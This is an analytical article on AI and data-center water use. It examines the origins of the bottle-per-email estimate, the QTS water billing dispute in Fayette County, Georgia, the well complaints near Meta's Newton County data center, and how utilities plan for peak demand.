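The claim that one AI-written email uses a bottle of water grew out of a paper from the same Riverside group. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* estimated that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, used a 500-milliliter bottle of water for every 10 to 50 replies, depending on location. The estimate included water lost at power plants as well as at the data center. Shaolei Ren, a co-author, discussed the work in The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023).

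According to Masley's *I might have found the specific way*, the water estimate used about 4 watt-hours of electricity per AI reply. At an average US site, each reply took 2.2 milliliters of cooling water, plus 3.142 liters per kilowatt-hour at the power plants. In Washington State, which relies on dams for electricity, the total was 47.5 milliliters per reply, but only about 5.5 milliliters without reservoir evaporation.

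In September 2024 The Washington Post worked with Ren on a new figure for GPT-4, a larger model. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) reported the result as 519 milliliters for a 100-word email. Like the earlier figure, the new figure assumed an average American data center and included water used by power plants, but the electricity estimate rose from 4 Wh to 140 Wh. Dividing 519 milliliters by 140 Wh gives 3.7 liters per kilowatt-hour, which matches the old on-site and power-plant rates added together, so nearly all the increase came from the electricity estimate. At those rates, only about 77 of the 519 milliliters would have been used at the data center.

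Coverage dropped these conditions as the number spread. Crouse named GPT-4 in the text, but the headline had only "ChatGPT". Fortune scaled the figure to 27 liters a year for one email a week. FlowingData's *energy used to generate an email with ai* (2024) described the bottle as water "for cooling data centers", which leaves out the water used at power plants and overstates the on-site share more than sixfold. Headlines on the subject were still appearing in June 2026, including *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

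The weak point is the 140 Wh. At that rate, a 10-kilowatt server would spend 50 seconds on a single email, but such servers handle many requests at once and answer each in seconds. *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025), written by an OpenAI employee, compares the estimate with OpenAI's prices. OpenAI was charging $5 to $10 per million output tokens (word fragments) for GPT-4o, so a 100-word email would have cost about a tenth of a cent or less. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 140 Wh of electricity alone would cost 1.4 cents. The employee thought the estimate might be about 1,000 times too high. The price comparison supports a factor of 12 to 23, unless OpenAI was selling at a loss, and it uses a later model than the one in the Post.

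Ren never published how he got the figure. Masley reconstructed a likely route from a podcast interview, in which Ren described scaling up from a smaller model:

- GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many as Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. At roughly 5 Wh per email for the smaller model, the larger one comes to about 133 Wh.
- GPT-4 probably used only a fraction of its parameters for each word, which would make this step about six times too high.
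- The test setup behind the Llama figure was perhaps 4 to 20 times less efficient than commercial servers.
- Stretching a short reply to a longer one, and then labeling a 150-word email as 100 words, would each add a factor of about 1.5.

Multiplied together, these errors make the estimate 54 to 270 times too high, and correcting them gives 0.5 to 2.6 Wh per email. Masley acknowledges that the errors aren't fully independent, and the reconstruction is a guess at how someone else did the calculation. He puts on-site water use at 0.3 milliliters per email, close to Google's figure for its own chatbot, but that uses the low end of his energy range, and the high end gives about 1.4 milliliters.

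### Current figures per prompt

Companies have since published their own figures. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure of 0.000085 gallons of water per query, or about 0.32 milliliters, and Google's figure of 0.24 Wh of electricity for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), Google reports 0.26 milliliters of water for that prompt, and the French company Mistral reports 45 milliliters for a 400-token reply from its assistant. Free Press Journal cites the UN report's figure of 29 milliliters per text prompt.

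| Estimate | Unit | Water (mL) | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside paper, 2023 | One GPT-3 reply | 10–50 | Site and power plants |
| Washington Post and Ren, 2024 | 100-word GPT-4 email | 519 | Site and power plants |
| Masley's reconstruction | The same email | 2–10 | Site and power plants |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.32 | Not stated |
| Google, 2025 | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.26 | Site only |
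| Mistral, 2025 | 400-token reply | 45 | Site and power plants |
| UN report, 2026 | One text prompt | 29 | Unclear |

Google's figure is low partly because it leaves out the water power plants use to generate the electricity. Mukherjee (2026) made this point in November in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. At the Riverside paper's average US rate, generating the query's 0.24 Wh uses about another 0.75 milliliters, for a total of roughly 1 milliliter. That is four times Google's figure but still only about 1/500 of the bottle.

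The boundary can't explain why Mistral's number is about 45 times higher than that total. The models, reply lengths and accounting all differ, and the companies made their own measurements. WIRED noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published its figure without defining an "average" query. The UN report is probably the United Nations University study that Masanet gave the lowest mark on 18 of 22 scores, including the one for stating what its water figures cover. The company figures and Masley's reconstruction make it plausible that a short text reply uses a few milliliters of water or less, but Mistral's disclosure is a reason not to treat five drops as typical of every model.

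Another way to test the bottle estimate is to multiply it by the number of queries. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* uses a daily total that implies about 2.5 billion chatbot queries a day. At 519 milliliters each, they would use about 125 billion gallons of water a year, more than half of one widely quoted total for all US data centers that includes water used by power plants.

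### On site or at the power plant

That total is 228 billion gallons. A pie chart in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Center for Water Policy talks about the extreme amounts of water* splits it into 17 billion gallons used directly for cooling and 211 billion used indirectly. The caption, which gives no year, describes all 228 billion as water "consumed at data centers", so a reader who trusts it would overestimate the water used at the sites by a factor of 13.

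The direct figure is the relevant one for a town wondering whether its pipes can serve a new data center. The other 211 billion gallons evaporated at power plants and reservoirs, often in a different watershed. Masley estimates that about half the water per kilowatt-hour on the US grid is evaporation from behind dams, which would continue if every data center closed. His argument is strong for dams that exist mainly for irrigation or flood control, but weaker for those built to sell power.

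The computing researcher Jonathan Koomey goes further, telling WIRED that he increasingly thinks data center totals should leave out power-plant water because people rarely count it for other industries. That is a good reason not to compare the 228 billion gallon total with, say, the water golf courses use on their grass. Leaving out power-plant water is less convincing as a general rule, because operators can shift water use between the data center and the power plant.

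How much water dry cooling appears to save can depend on whether the analyst counts hydropower's water losses. Suppose a site replaces its evaporative towers with dry coolers, which lowers its WUE from 1 to 0 and raises its PUE from 1.1 to 1.4. The site saves 1 liter per kilowatt-hour of computing, but it uses more electricity, so power plants lose more water. At the Riverside paper's 3.142 liters per kilowatt-hour, they lose an extra 0.94 liters, which cancels nearly all of the saving. At 1.11, the figure without hydropower, they lose an extra 0.33 liters, and two thirds of the saving remains.

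## Two Georgia water stories checked against local records

In two widely reported stories from Georgia, the main question is who or what caused a water problem. In Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, the data center developer QTS used millions of gallons of piped water before the county sent a bill. On the edge of Newton County, east of Atlanta, families near a Meta data center say its construction put mud in their private wells. Public records are enough to answer most of the questions about Fayetteville but few about the wells, because the local development authority did no well study before construction began.

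### Fayetteville: from a utility bill to national headlines

QTS, which is owned by the private equity firm Blackstone, is building a 615-acre campus about 20 miles south of downtown Atlanta and buys water for it from the Fayette County Water System. On May 15, 2025, the utility's director, Vanessa Tigert, wrote to QTS asking for $147,474 for more than 29 million gallons that the utility had failed to account for, and QTS paid. She wrote that one water connection had been installed "without the knowledge or inspection" of the water system and that another was not linked to the company's account.

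The letter stayed out of the news for almost a year. James Clifton, a local attorney running for the county's Board of Commissioners, obtained it through a records request and posted it on Facebook around the end of April 2026, the same month the Fayetteville City Council voted to ban new data centers. On May 7, E&E News, which Politico owns, published *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026). National outlets rewrote the story within days. Gizmodo wrote that the data center "secretly" guzzled the water, and The Post Millennial wrote that it drained 30 million gallons, "leaving residents high and dry".

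The county then disowned much of its letter. Its administrator, Steve Rapson, gave his account in a local newspaper story, The Citizen's *Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy*. In a May 13 statement, *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026), Fayette County called the letter "unclear" and blamed the missing bills on a switch to smart meters.

The claim of a secret hookup has the least support. The utility's records list QTS as a customer at 167 Tyrone Road, with a meter dating from July 30, 2024, and the utility billed the company throughout the following winter. Officials disagree only about whether staff knew of one particular connection, which the inspection report would settle if it were found. Tigert wrote that they did not know. A year later she told Skibell that they might have known, that she hadn't been able to find the inspection report, and that "I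 may have hit 'send' too soon." Rapson, her boss, told The Citizen that staff had inspected the meter and believed the new system was reading it.

The smart-meter explanation is plausible because the county was replacing about 33,000 meters, and a contractor told the county's water committee in February 2025 that the work was almost 80 percent complete. But the local correction is also too simple. Rapson described one missed meter. In a table footnote in Fayette County's *Water Committee Agenda* (2025) for May 14, the day before Tigert's letter, staff wrote that they had "backbilled" QTS on two meters, one 10-inch and one 8-inch, for "usage not captured since 07.2024".

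The same table listed QTS first among the county's 25 largest customers, with 30,195,982 gallons. So the county had reported the missing water in the packet for a public meeting a year before the story broke. It did so only in a footnote, but a reporter who read the packets would have found it.

### How much water, and over how long

"Thirty million gallons" means little without a period, and the people involved gave at least four. Tom's Hardware reported that Tigert estimated about four months and QTS 9 to 15. Rapson told The Citizen that the bill for the missed meter covered about six. Each one gives a different share of the 17.3 million gallons that the county system produces a day:

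| Period | Who gave it | Gallons a day | Share of county production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Tigert, from memory in 2026 | 238,000 | 1.4% |
| 6 months | Rapson, for one meter | 159,000 | 0.9% |
| 9 months | County billing footnote, May 2025 | 106,000 | 0.6% |
| 15 months | QTS's upper figure | 64,000 | 0.4% |

The footnote is the best evidence because county staff wrote it at the time, for their own committee, before anyone had a public position to defend. It points to a period of about nine months, from the end of July 2024 to April 2025. In December, January and February, the utility also billed QTS for an average of about 34,000 gallons a day on the meters it was reading. Adding that water brings the total to about 0.8 percent of production, which supports the county's claim that QTS uses less than 1 percent.

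The claim slightly understates QTS's share of water production in 2026. Rapson put the company's monthly bills during peak construction at $35,000 to $38,000. At the construction rate of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, that is 5.4 to 5.9 million gallons a month, or 1.0 to 1.1 percent of production. It is still below 1 percent of the 22.8 million gallons a day that the county's permit allows.

According to Assistant County Administrator Jason Tinsley, some residents made a much larger error by treating the whole back-bill as one month's use. That would be about a million gallons a day, or nearly 6 percent of production. The mistake is understandable because the county's own table listed all 30.2 million gallons under April.

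Clifton told Skibell that QTS is the county's largest water consumer in most months. Fayette County ranked it 13th in December 2024, and it was 16th in January and 8th in February, but those rankings left out water from two QTS meters that were going unread. If the missing water is spread evenly over nine months, QTS comes second in all three, behind only the City of Fayetteville, which bought 17.6 to 20.2 million gallons a month for its own residents and businesses. Clifton is therefore right only if the ranking is limited to final users, which excludes the city. Tigert also called QTS "our largest customer."

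### A bill that doesn't match the rate

The county's statement gave a price of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons for the past water use, twice the normal rate. At that price, 29 million gallons should have cost about $187,000, but QTS's bill was $147,474, or about $5.09 per 1,000 gallons.

A mix of two rates would explain it. The Fayette County Water System ordinarily charges $3.23 per 1,000 gallons. About 16.2 million gallons at $6.46 and 13.2 million at $3.23 come to roughly $147,300, within $200 of the bill. That split also matches two details in The Citizen's story. Rapson put the charge for the one missed meter at about $100,000, which is close to the price of 16.2 million gallons at the higher rate, and the paper reported that the letter tied more than 13 million gallons to a single connection.

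It is less clear why the 13.2 million gallons cost half as much. QTS may already have paid the ordinary price for that water and owed only the difference. In that case the company had used about 16 million gallons without a bill, and the headline figure is nearly double what it should be. Or the county may have been billing for that water for the first time, at the ordinary price, and charged the construction rate on only the rest. The footnote fits the second explanation better, since staff wrote that they had backbilled both meters.

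The committee's table also attributes $231,026.95 to QTS for April, or $7.65 per 1,000 gallons, which is above the county's top rate. Nothing in the packet explains the figure, and a day later Tigert wrote asking for about $84,000 less. Staff may have corrected an excessive first charge, but that is a guess. The county could clear this up by releasing the billing history for each meter.

### Water pressure, lawns and the peak limit

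Skibell reported that the utility found the connections after residents of the nearby Annelise Park subdivision noticed low water pressure. Many readers will have concluded that QTS caused it. Rapson replied that the person who complained had a problem with a private well. QTS takes only piped water, and the county system has no wells, so the company's use could not have drained that well. The county later installed pressure monitors in the area, and Tinsley said they had shown no problem.

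The monitors are weak evidence because they went in after the complaint. QTS's small share of county production doesn't settle the question either, because it is an average and pressure depends on demand at a given hour. Skibell wrote about several residents, while Rapson wrote about one. If Rapson is right about the well, QTS probably didn't cause that complaint, but nobody has shown what the pressure in Annelise Park was at the time.

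The story that residents had to ration water while QTS drew it freely is based mostly on Clifton, who told Skibell that the utility had asked households to stop watering their lawns. TechRadar reported that officials were imposing conservation measures. Rapson told The Citizen that "we haven't told anybody to stop doing anything," and the county has set no mandatory restrictions. A voluntary request to conserve would roughly fit both Clifton's and Rapson's accounts.

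The dates are a bigger problem for the rationing story. The drought and the lawn notice came in the spring of 2026, about a year after the unbilled use ended. TechRadar combined them, which made it seem that households were saving water while the data center secretly took it. A fairer complaint is that QTS was still using water for irrigation during the drought. The company said it was looking into using stormwater or roof runoff instead.

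Skibell also wrote that the 29 million gallons far exceeded the "peak limit" agreed during planning. A peak limit is normally a rate, such as gallons per day, so comparing it with a total requires knowing the period the total covers, which was in dispute. Ryan Hunter, QTS's chief operating officer, told The Citizen that the company had stayed within the estimates it submitted for its Development of Regional Impact review, which Georgia requires for very large projects. In its statement, the county attributed the matter to a misunderstanding "about how much water QTS is allowed to use" but didn't give the allowed amount, and neither did Skibell or The Citizen. The review filing should contain it, and comparing it with the month QTS used the most water would show who is right.

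### What the promise of low water use left out

QTS has long told people in Fayetteville that its campus will need very little water, because it cools its computers with closed loops that don't evaporate any. Estimates of the amount vary. QTS's *Data Center Campus* compares the campus's water use with that of about four American households. The Citizen reported four households *per building*, or 52 for the 13 buildings now planned. Niki Vanderslice, who heads the county's development authority, put the whole campus at fewer than 100 homes. All of these amounts are small for a water system that produces 17.3 million gallons a day.

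They describe the finished campus, though, and construction may last another three to five years. About 8,000 workers are on site at peak times. The site has two concrete plants, and crews use water to keep down dust, wash trucks before they leave, and fill and test the cooling loops. Rapson's billing figures imply about 180,000 to 190,000 gallons a day, roughly the use of 600 households at 300 gallons each. Over three to five years, that would total roughly 200 to 350 million gallons.

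*A Concerned Citizen Questions QTS and Fayette County Water*, a resident's letter to the editor of The Citizen, made this point, complaining of millions of gallons going to dust control, concrete and site preparation alone. Tinsley answered that any large industrial project on the site would need as much water during construction. That is probably true, and over the long run the campus may well use less than the alternatives. Kenneth Hamner's column in the same paper, *The QTS Water Story Is Real. It's Just Not About QTS*, noted that the land could have held 1,200 homes, which at 300 gallons each would permanently draw about twice what the construction site does. But residents who hear "four households" in a drought and then learn about 600 have reason to feel misled.

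### What each side had at stake

Clifton published the letter shortly before a primary election in which he was a candidate, and he has an interest in making the county look negligent. The county has an interest in protecting QTS because officials expect the campus to bring in tens of millions of dollars a year in property taxes, and QTS's construction water earns the county water system just under $500,000 a year. A week before Tigert wrote her letter, the commissioners' agenda included an agreement with QTS about a traffic signal and guardrail (Fayette County, 2025). Such agreements are ordinary, but the county was dealing with QTS as a partner while it was also supposed to be checking the company's meters.

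The utility did not fine QTS. Gregory Pierce, who directs the UCLA Water Resources Group, told Skibell this was unusual and guessed that the county did not want to upset a large new customer. Tigert more or less agreed, saying, "It's called customer service." But Rapson blamed his own staff, which makes his explanation more credible than if he had blamed someone else.

Hamner's column is the sharpest rebuttal of the national coverage. He is an alternate member of the planning commission in neighboring Peachtree City, and he wrote in the column that he had covered Clifton's "pattern of dishonesty" several times before. His facts come mostly from The Citizen's interviews with Rapson and Tinsley, so the column doesn't independently confirm the county's account. It also repeats the claims of a single meter and six months, both of which the billing footnote contradicts. Hamner doesn't promote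 the company, though. He demanded a public accounting from the county, and in June *The View From Flat Creek Trail* (Hamner, 2026) described shaking walls and a lost view of the stars beside the campus.

Fortune (2026) reported the correction the day before Hamner's column appeared, though Hamner thought nobody outside the county had noticed it. In July, Atlanta Tribune (2026) reported that the county had backed away from the letter's claims. The public accounting was slower. According to Fayette County's *Water Committee Schedule*, the committee's May 13 meeting, on the day of the county's statement, did not take place, and the committee next met on June 10. In November, Focal News' *Fayetteville police probe shooting threat found at QTS data center* (2026) reported a separate dispute, in which QTS had been threatened with a lawsuit over water pollution.

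### Newton County: mud in the wells

*Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* (Tan, The New York Times, July 2025) brought the Newton County story to a national audience. Beverly and Jeff Morris bought a house and six acres in 2016 and get their water from a private well. In 2018 Meta broke ground on a data center 1,000 feet away. The couple told Tan that their dishwasher, washing machine and toilet stopped working within months, and that the kitchen and bathroom taps later ran dry. Jeff Morris traced the problems to sediment. The couple replaced most of their appliances in 2019, 2021 and 2024, and they can't afford a new well, which would cost $25,000.

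Tan reported that three neighbors had also had problems with their wells since the data center arrived. Chris Wilson, three doors down, was changing his water filters every month instead of every year. In May 2026 a reporter for WSB-TV (2026) went door to door and heard more mixed accounts. Victor Chafin told him that his well now turned muddy after even a little rain, though he couldn't say that Meta was the reason. A homeowner across the street said his water was fine.

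The Morrises complain that mud clogged their pipes, but the headline about taps running dry suggests that the data center used up the groundwater. The story adds to that impression by describing a county heading for a water shortage by 2030. Meta doesn't pump groundwater at the site. It buys water from the county authority, which draws on a reservoir.

Reports of how much water Meta buys differ by a factor of five. Mike Hopkins, who runs the county's water authority, told Tan that Meta took about 10 percent of the county's daily water use, and Tan gave 500,000 gallons a day as typical for a data center like Meta's. WSB-TV reported about 102,000 gallons a day, or 2 percent. Both pairs of figures imply a county total of about 5 million gallons a day, so the disagreement is over Meta's share. Neither report cited a meter reading. A reading would help the county plan its supply but wouldn't show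 what happened to the wells.

The site is also an odd symbol of the AI boom, because the clearing and blasting the neighbors complain about began four years before ChatGPT came out. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the site was among the first of its kind in Georgia, which then had only a handful of large data centers that mainly powered cloud services and digital platforms.

### Meta's study

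Meta offered to study the Morrises' well after More Perfect Union, an activist media outlet, made a video in May 2025 about some of their complaints. The company's account of the result has since grown firmer. In June 2025 it wrote to the couple that the data center was likely not the cause. The next month it told Tan that an effect on the area's groundwater supply was "unlikely". In May 2026 it told WSB-TV that its study had found "no impact". Meta may have done more work in between, or it may have restated the same finding more strongly. None of these stories quotes the study, so outsiders can't check its methods.

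The company's latest argument is that groundwater flows away from the families' properties and that all the water for construction and operation came from a local utility. The point about the utility answers an accusation that the families aren't making. The direction of flow is more relevant, because mud from the construction site would be unlikely to travel upstream underground. But blasting can shake loose sediment already in the rock around a well, whichever way the water flows. Wells in this part of Georgia also generally draw from cracks in hard rock, where water can take paths that the general direction of flow doesn't predict. That direction might also have been different in 2018, before crews cleared and regraded the land.

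### The jar in Congress

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, visited the Morrises in the spring of 2026 and took a jar of brown water to a congressional hearing in May. In an exchange that went viral, she told an official of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), "The only difference between clean water and this is a data center."

The jar was good evidence that the water contained sediment, but no evidence of where the sediment came from. It may also have made the tap water look worse than it is. When a reporter from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution visited that summer, the couple were flushing their whole-house filter every two days and collecting the runoff in jars. Its color ranged from that of iced tea to that of used frying oil. A filter concentrates the sediment from all the water that passes through it, so if Ocasio-Cortez's jar came from a flush, it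 held two days' worth. Even so, the couple have stopped drinking from the well and haul in 55 gallons a day for their horses.

The EPA promised to look into the reports, according to WSB-TV. It later replied in an unsigned letter that neither it nor the state of Georgia regulates private drinking-water wells. In July, Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wrote to the EPA's administrator that the agency had "largely remained on the sidelines" and asked it to issue guidance for local communities (Warnock, 2026, *Senator Warnock to EPA Administrator Zeldin on Data Centers*). Guidance might help other towns negotiate with developers, but it wouldn't get the Morrises' well tested.

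The Morrises and three other families sued Meta around the beginning of September 2026, Jackson and Hansen (2026) reported in *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The families allege that tree clearing, blasting and excavation disturbed the aquifer and sent silt into their wells, and they complain about noise, dust and bright lights at night. Meta called such lawsuits "baseless". The families are also suing the Joint Development Authority, a four-county agency that manages the industrial park and gave Meta tax incentives. According to the complaint, the counties receive up to $5 million a year from Meta.

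### What would show the cause

The families' best evidence is timing. Several households noticed trouble after construction began, and heavy earthwork near a well can plausibly stir up sediment. But timing can't rule out an aging well, a cracked casing or a badly sealed wellhead. The timing is also unclear, because in one passage of Tan's story the Morrises' trouble begins within months of the 2018 groundbreaking, and in another it begins soon after Meta bulldozed the forest in 2019. *They Retired Here for a Country Idyll. But Meta Had Other Plans* (Potts, 2026), a New Republic feature from October, introduces the couple with the line that life "wasn't like this until the data center came along", which is accurate about the order of events but doesn't establish the cause.

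The most useful evidence would have been a test of the wells done before 2018. Ben Sheidler, the spokesman for the Joint Development Authority, told Tan that the authority didn't commission one. He added that the timing could be a coincidence and that 1,000 feet is "a pretty significant distance". The authority is now a defendant. An inspection report from the Morrises' purchase in 2016, if one exists, would be a partial substitute.

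Several other kinds of evidence are still available:

- A camera lowered into each well would show whether the casing has cracked or corroded, which can let in mud without any help from a construction site.
- A laboratory could compare the sediment with soil from Meta's site and with the rock around the well. Surface clay would point toward runoff or a leaking wellhead, and fresh rock fragments toward blasting or a failing well.
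- The contractor's blasting and grading logs would give exact dates to set against the neighbors' repair bills and filter purchases.
- Samples from every well within a mile or so, taken on the same days before and after rain, would show whether the mud gets worse closer to the site.

The last of these would have to allow for differences between the wells. WSB-TV found a clean well across the street from a muddy one, which is some evidence against a general disturbance of the groundwater. It is weaker evidence in fractured rock, where neighbors can draw from separate cracks, and a deeper or newer well might escape damage that ruins an old one. Chafin says his water turns muddy after light rain, which suggests that surface water is getting in quickly. Either stripped land uphill or a poor well seal could explain that.

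Meta finished the data center in 2024, but the Morrises' filter was still filling with sediment in the summer of 2026. Mud from a single disturbance usually clears as a well is pumped, so either the construction did lasting damage or something else is wrong with the well.

The coverage describes only one investigation of the wells, a study that Meta paid for. The Times, WSB-TV and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported no independent laboratory test of the sediment. Construction is a plausible cause, but the public evidence doesn't establish either that or Meta's claim of "no impact." The lawsuit could produce better evidence, because the families' lawyers can demand the full study and the blasting logs, and both sides will probably have to hire experts to examine the wells.

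## National water shares and local peak demand

The best-known argument that news coverage exaggerates data centers' water use comes from *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, a post by Masley, the blogger who caught the unit error in *Empire of AI*. By his count, US data centers consumed about 50 million gallons a day on site in 2023, or 0.04 percent of the roughly 132 billion gallons of fresh water the country consumed each day. Including the water that evaporates at power plants raises the share to roughly 0.2 percent. He assumes that AI made up a fifth of data center activity, which puts AI's on-site share at 0.008 percent.

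Masley objects to stories that report data centers' water use in millions of gallons without comparing it to anything, or that compare it only to household use, when farms and factories use millions of gallons too. Forecasts imply that data centers' electricity use could triple by 2030. He estimates that they would then use 150 million gallons of water a day on site, about as much as 260 square miles of irrigated corn, or 1 percent of the country's irrigated corn. He also thinks towns get a lot in return. In Bateman and Masley (2026), *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he said that Loudoun County, Virginia, collects about $1.3 billion a year from data centers that use about 10 percent of its water.

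Masley, a former high school physics teacher, told WIRED that he is "just some guy" interested in the coverage. His website says that a grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays for his work. He denies allegations that the AI industry pays him, and he writes that he is very worried about risks from advanced AI, which a paid advocate would be unlikely to publicize. The industry does make the same argument. In November 2025 the co-chairs of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, wrote for Fox News that data centers' water use was "less than America's golf courses". One of them, former senator Kyrsten Sinema, was promoting a data center project in Arizona at the time.

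### Comparing like with like

The 0.04 percent figure holds up because its numerator and denominator both measure water consumption. Several of the other comparisons mix consumption with water delivered or withdrawn. Correcting them changes some results only slightly and others by as much as a factor of nine.

| Data centers' on-site use compared with | As published | Mismatch | Like for like |
|---|---|---|---|
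| All US fresh water consumed, 2023 | 0.04% | None | 0.04% |
| US public water supply, 2023 | 0.13% | Consumption against withdrawal | About 0.2% by withdrawal, 1.2% by consumption |
| Golf courses, 2023 | 3% | Consumption against water applied | About 4% of all water, 20–60% of drinking water |
| Towns of 16,000 people (AI only) | 8 towns | Consumption against deliveries | About 10 by input, 60 by consumption |
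| US steel production, 2030 | 8% | Consumption against withdrawal | Unknown |

The public supply row matters most to a water utility. Masley divides the 50 million gallons that data centers consume by the roughly 40 billion that utilities withdraw. But *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that customers consume only about 12 percent of that water, compared with about 75 percent for a data center. Masley's comparison with towns also sets AI's consumption against the total water supplied. Masley's hometown of Webster, Massachusetts, gets 1.4 million gallons a day from its utility but evaporates little of it, so AI consumes as much water as many more than eight Websters.

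In comparisons with golf courses, the source of the water matters more than the unit. By Masley's percentages, US courses use 1.7 to 2.1 billion gallons a day, but a national survey cited by Han and colleagues found that only 7 to 9 percent of golf's water is municipal drinking water. Data centers mostly buy drinking water, with estimates ranging from 57 percent of their supply, in an industry analysis that Masley cites, to 94 percent at one large operator. By these figures, data centers in 2024 used between a fifth and three fifths as much drinking water as all US golf courses combined.

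Food comparisons have a similar problem, because most of the water they count doesn't come from a public supply. WIRED noted that a burger takes more than 400 gallons to produce. Most of that is rain that fell on the cattle's feed, and less than 2 percent could have come from a public water system, so the comparable figure is under 8 gallons. Masley's farm chart is better because it leaves out rain and counts only irrigation. Corn is a reasonable comparison for a county worried about its aquifer, but not for a town worried about its treatment plant, because irrigation water doesn't pass through the plant.

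Masley acknowledges that the steel and mining figures on his chart are withdrawals and says he will correct it. Even with all of these corrections, data centers are not a big national user of water. Han and colleagues, who are much more worried than he is, project that data centers will account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of public water withdrawals in 2030, and 4 to 7 percent of consumption, if they use as much water per unit of computing as they did in 2024. If water use per unit of computing falls steadily, the shares would be about half that.

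### Why utilities plan for the hottest day

A water utility builds for the day of highest demand, plus a margin for fires and droughts. Engineers therefore describe each customer by its peaking factor, its use on its heaviest day divided by its use on an average day. Homes, offices and ordinary industry together usually have a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Data centers with cooling towers evaporate water all year, and their factor is only a little above 2. A newer design runs on dry coolers most of the time and sprays water only in hot weather, perhaps 5 to 15 percent of the year. It uses much less water over the year but uses most of it in a few weeks, when the town's other customers also use the most.

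The best records of data centers' peak water demand come from West Des Moines, Iowa, where the water utility publishes monthly sales to its 20 largest customers. One is a data center, evidently Microsoft's. From 2022 to 2025, it used 4.3 times as much water in its heaviest month as in its average month. Han and colleagues multiplied that by 1.5, the minimum ratio California regulators use to estimate a month's peak day from its average day, to estimate that the site's peak daily use was about 6.5 times its average. No other large customer had a ratio close to this. The site uses little water in winter, but it still bought more water than any other customer in both 2024 and 2025. In 2022 the utility announced that it would consider more data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak use.

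Peak demand is the main weakness in Masley's argument about drinking water. He reasons that where raw water is plentiful, a "large, consistent buyer" gives the utility money to expand, and everyone's unit costs fall. That is true of a factory that uses water at the same rate all year, but a data center that takes most of its water in July needs a large pipe and buys very little water through it over the year.

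### What *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates

The paper's title refers to the bottle-per-email estimate. Co-author Shaolei Ren supplied that estimate but, according to Masley, no longer agrees with it. The new paper mostly avoids the flaw that undermined the estimate because it uses companies' reported water use instead of a guess about one model's electricity use.

Han and colleagues took 2024 figures from five hyperscale operators and seven colocation companies, which rent space to other firms. Weighted by computing energy, the two groups averaged 0.55 and 0.65 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour, respectively. They applied those rates to a range of forecasts of computing electricity, then divided by the share of withdrawn water that evaporates to get total withdrawals. They multiplied the daily average by a peaking factor of 4.5 and priced each million gallons a day of capacity at $10 million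 to $40 million.

| 2024 to 2030 | Water intensity stays at 2024 level | Intensity falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average use in 2030 (million gallons a day) | 223–402 | 118–214 |
| New peak capacity needed (million gallons a day) | 697–1,451 | 227–604 |
| Value of that capacity | $7–58 billion | $2–24 billion |

The paper's headline is that data centers could need about as much new capacity as New York City uses on an average day, roughly 1 billion gallons. But the sites don't all peak on the same day, and no single system would have to supply them all. The dollar figure is also not a forecast of spending, because some of the capacity already exists and the price range comes from 17 projects, including some wastewater plants, whose costs ran from about $6 million to $86 million per million gallons a day.

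The factor of 4.5 is the most doubtful figure. It is roughly the 3.5 to 3.7 found for data centers across Northern Virginia, plus a 25 percent planning margin. The researchers call it conservative, which is true for dry-cooled sites. But one operator, evidently Google, accounts for 72 percent of the water that the five hyperscale companies withdraw, and it relies heavily on cooling towers. In the part of The Dalles where its data center is the main customer, the measured factor is 2.2. Using a factor of 2.5 throughout would put the new capacity in the first column at about 390 to 810 million gallons a day.

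The second column probably errs in the opposite direction. If companies cut their yearly use by spraying water only on hot days, the peaking factor should rise as the average falls. The paper holds the factor at 4.5, so the table would overstate the drop in capacity needed.

Some of the paper's inputs are also weak. The seven colocation companies cover only about 22 percent of that part of the industry, and the researchers had to assume how much of several companies' business is in the United States. They also counted smaller corporate data centers as using no water. I trust the paper's general point about peaks much more than its national total.

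### From a yearly average to a peak day

A planned Microsoft site in Wisconsin could use far more water on the hottest days than its annual total suggests. Public records list up to 8.4 million gallons a year for the site, an average of about 23,000 gallons a day. Because the climate is cool, the site needs water for cooling for at most 480 hours a year, but on the hottest days it may need 0.7 million gallons a day, which would use up the full year's water in 12 days.

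In a town like Webster, which has 16,000 people and water deliveries of 1.4 million gallons a day, the site would add 1.6 percent to annual demand. The last national survey of spare capacity, done for the Environmental Protection Agency in 2006, found that systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people could treat an average of 0.84 million gallons a day more than they needed on their peak day. The site's request would take 83 percent of that surplus. It would exceed the average surplus of 0.68 million gallons a day for systems serving 3,301 to 10,000 people.

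Applying the paper's general factor of 4.5 to the site's yearly average would give a peak of only about 104,000 gallons, or 12 percent of the town's surplus, so the industry-wide factor is not useful for planning at a single site. The survey is also old, and its averages don't show how much water systems vary. For systems serving more than 10,000 people, the researchers estimate a median surplus of only 0.2 million gallons, though they used the rough method of subtracting one median from another.

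Masley cites an average commercial price of $5.56 per 1,000 gallons, so selling 8.4 million gallons a year would bring the utility about $47,000. At $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day, the capacity would cost $7 million to $28 million. Water sales alone would take 150 years or more to cover that.

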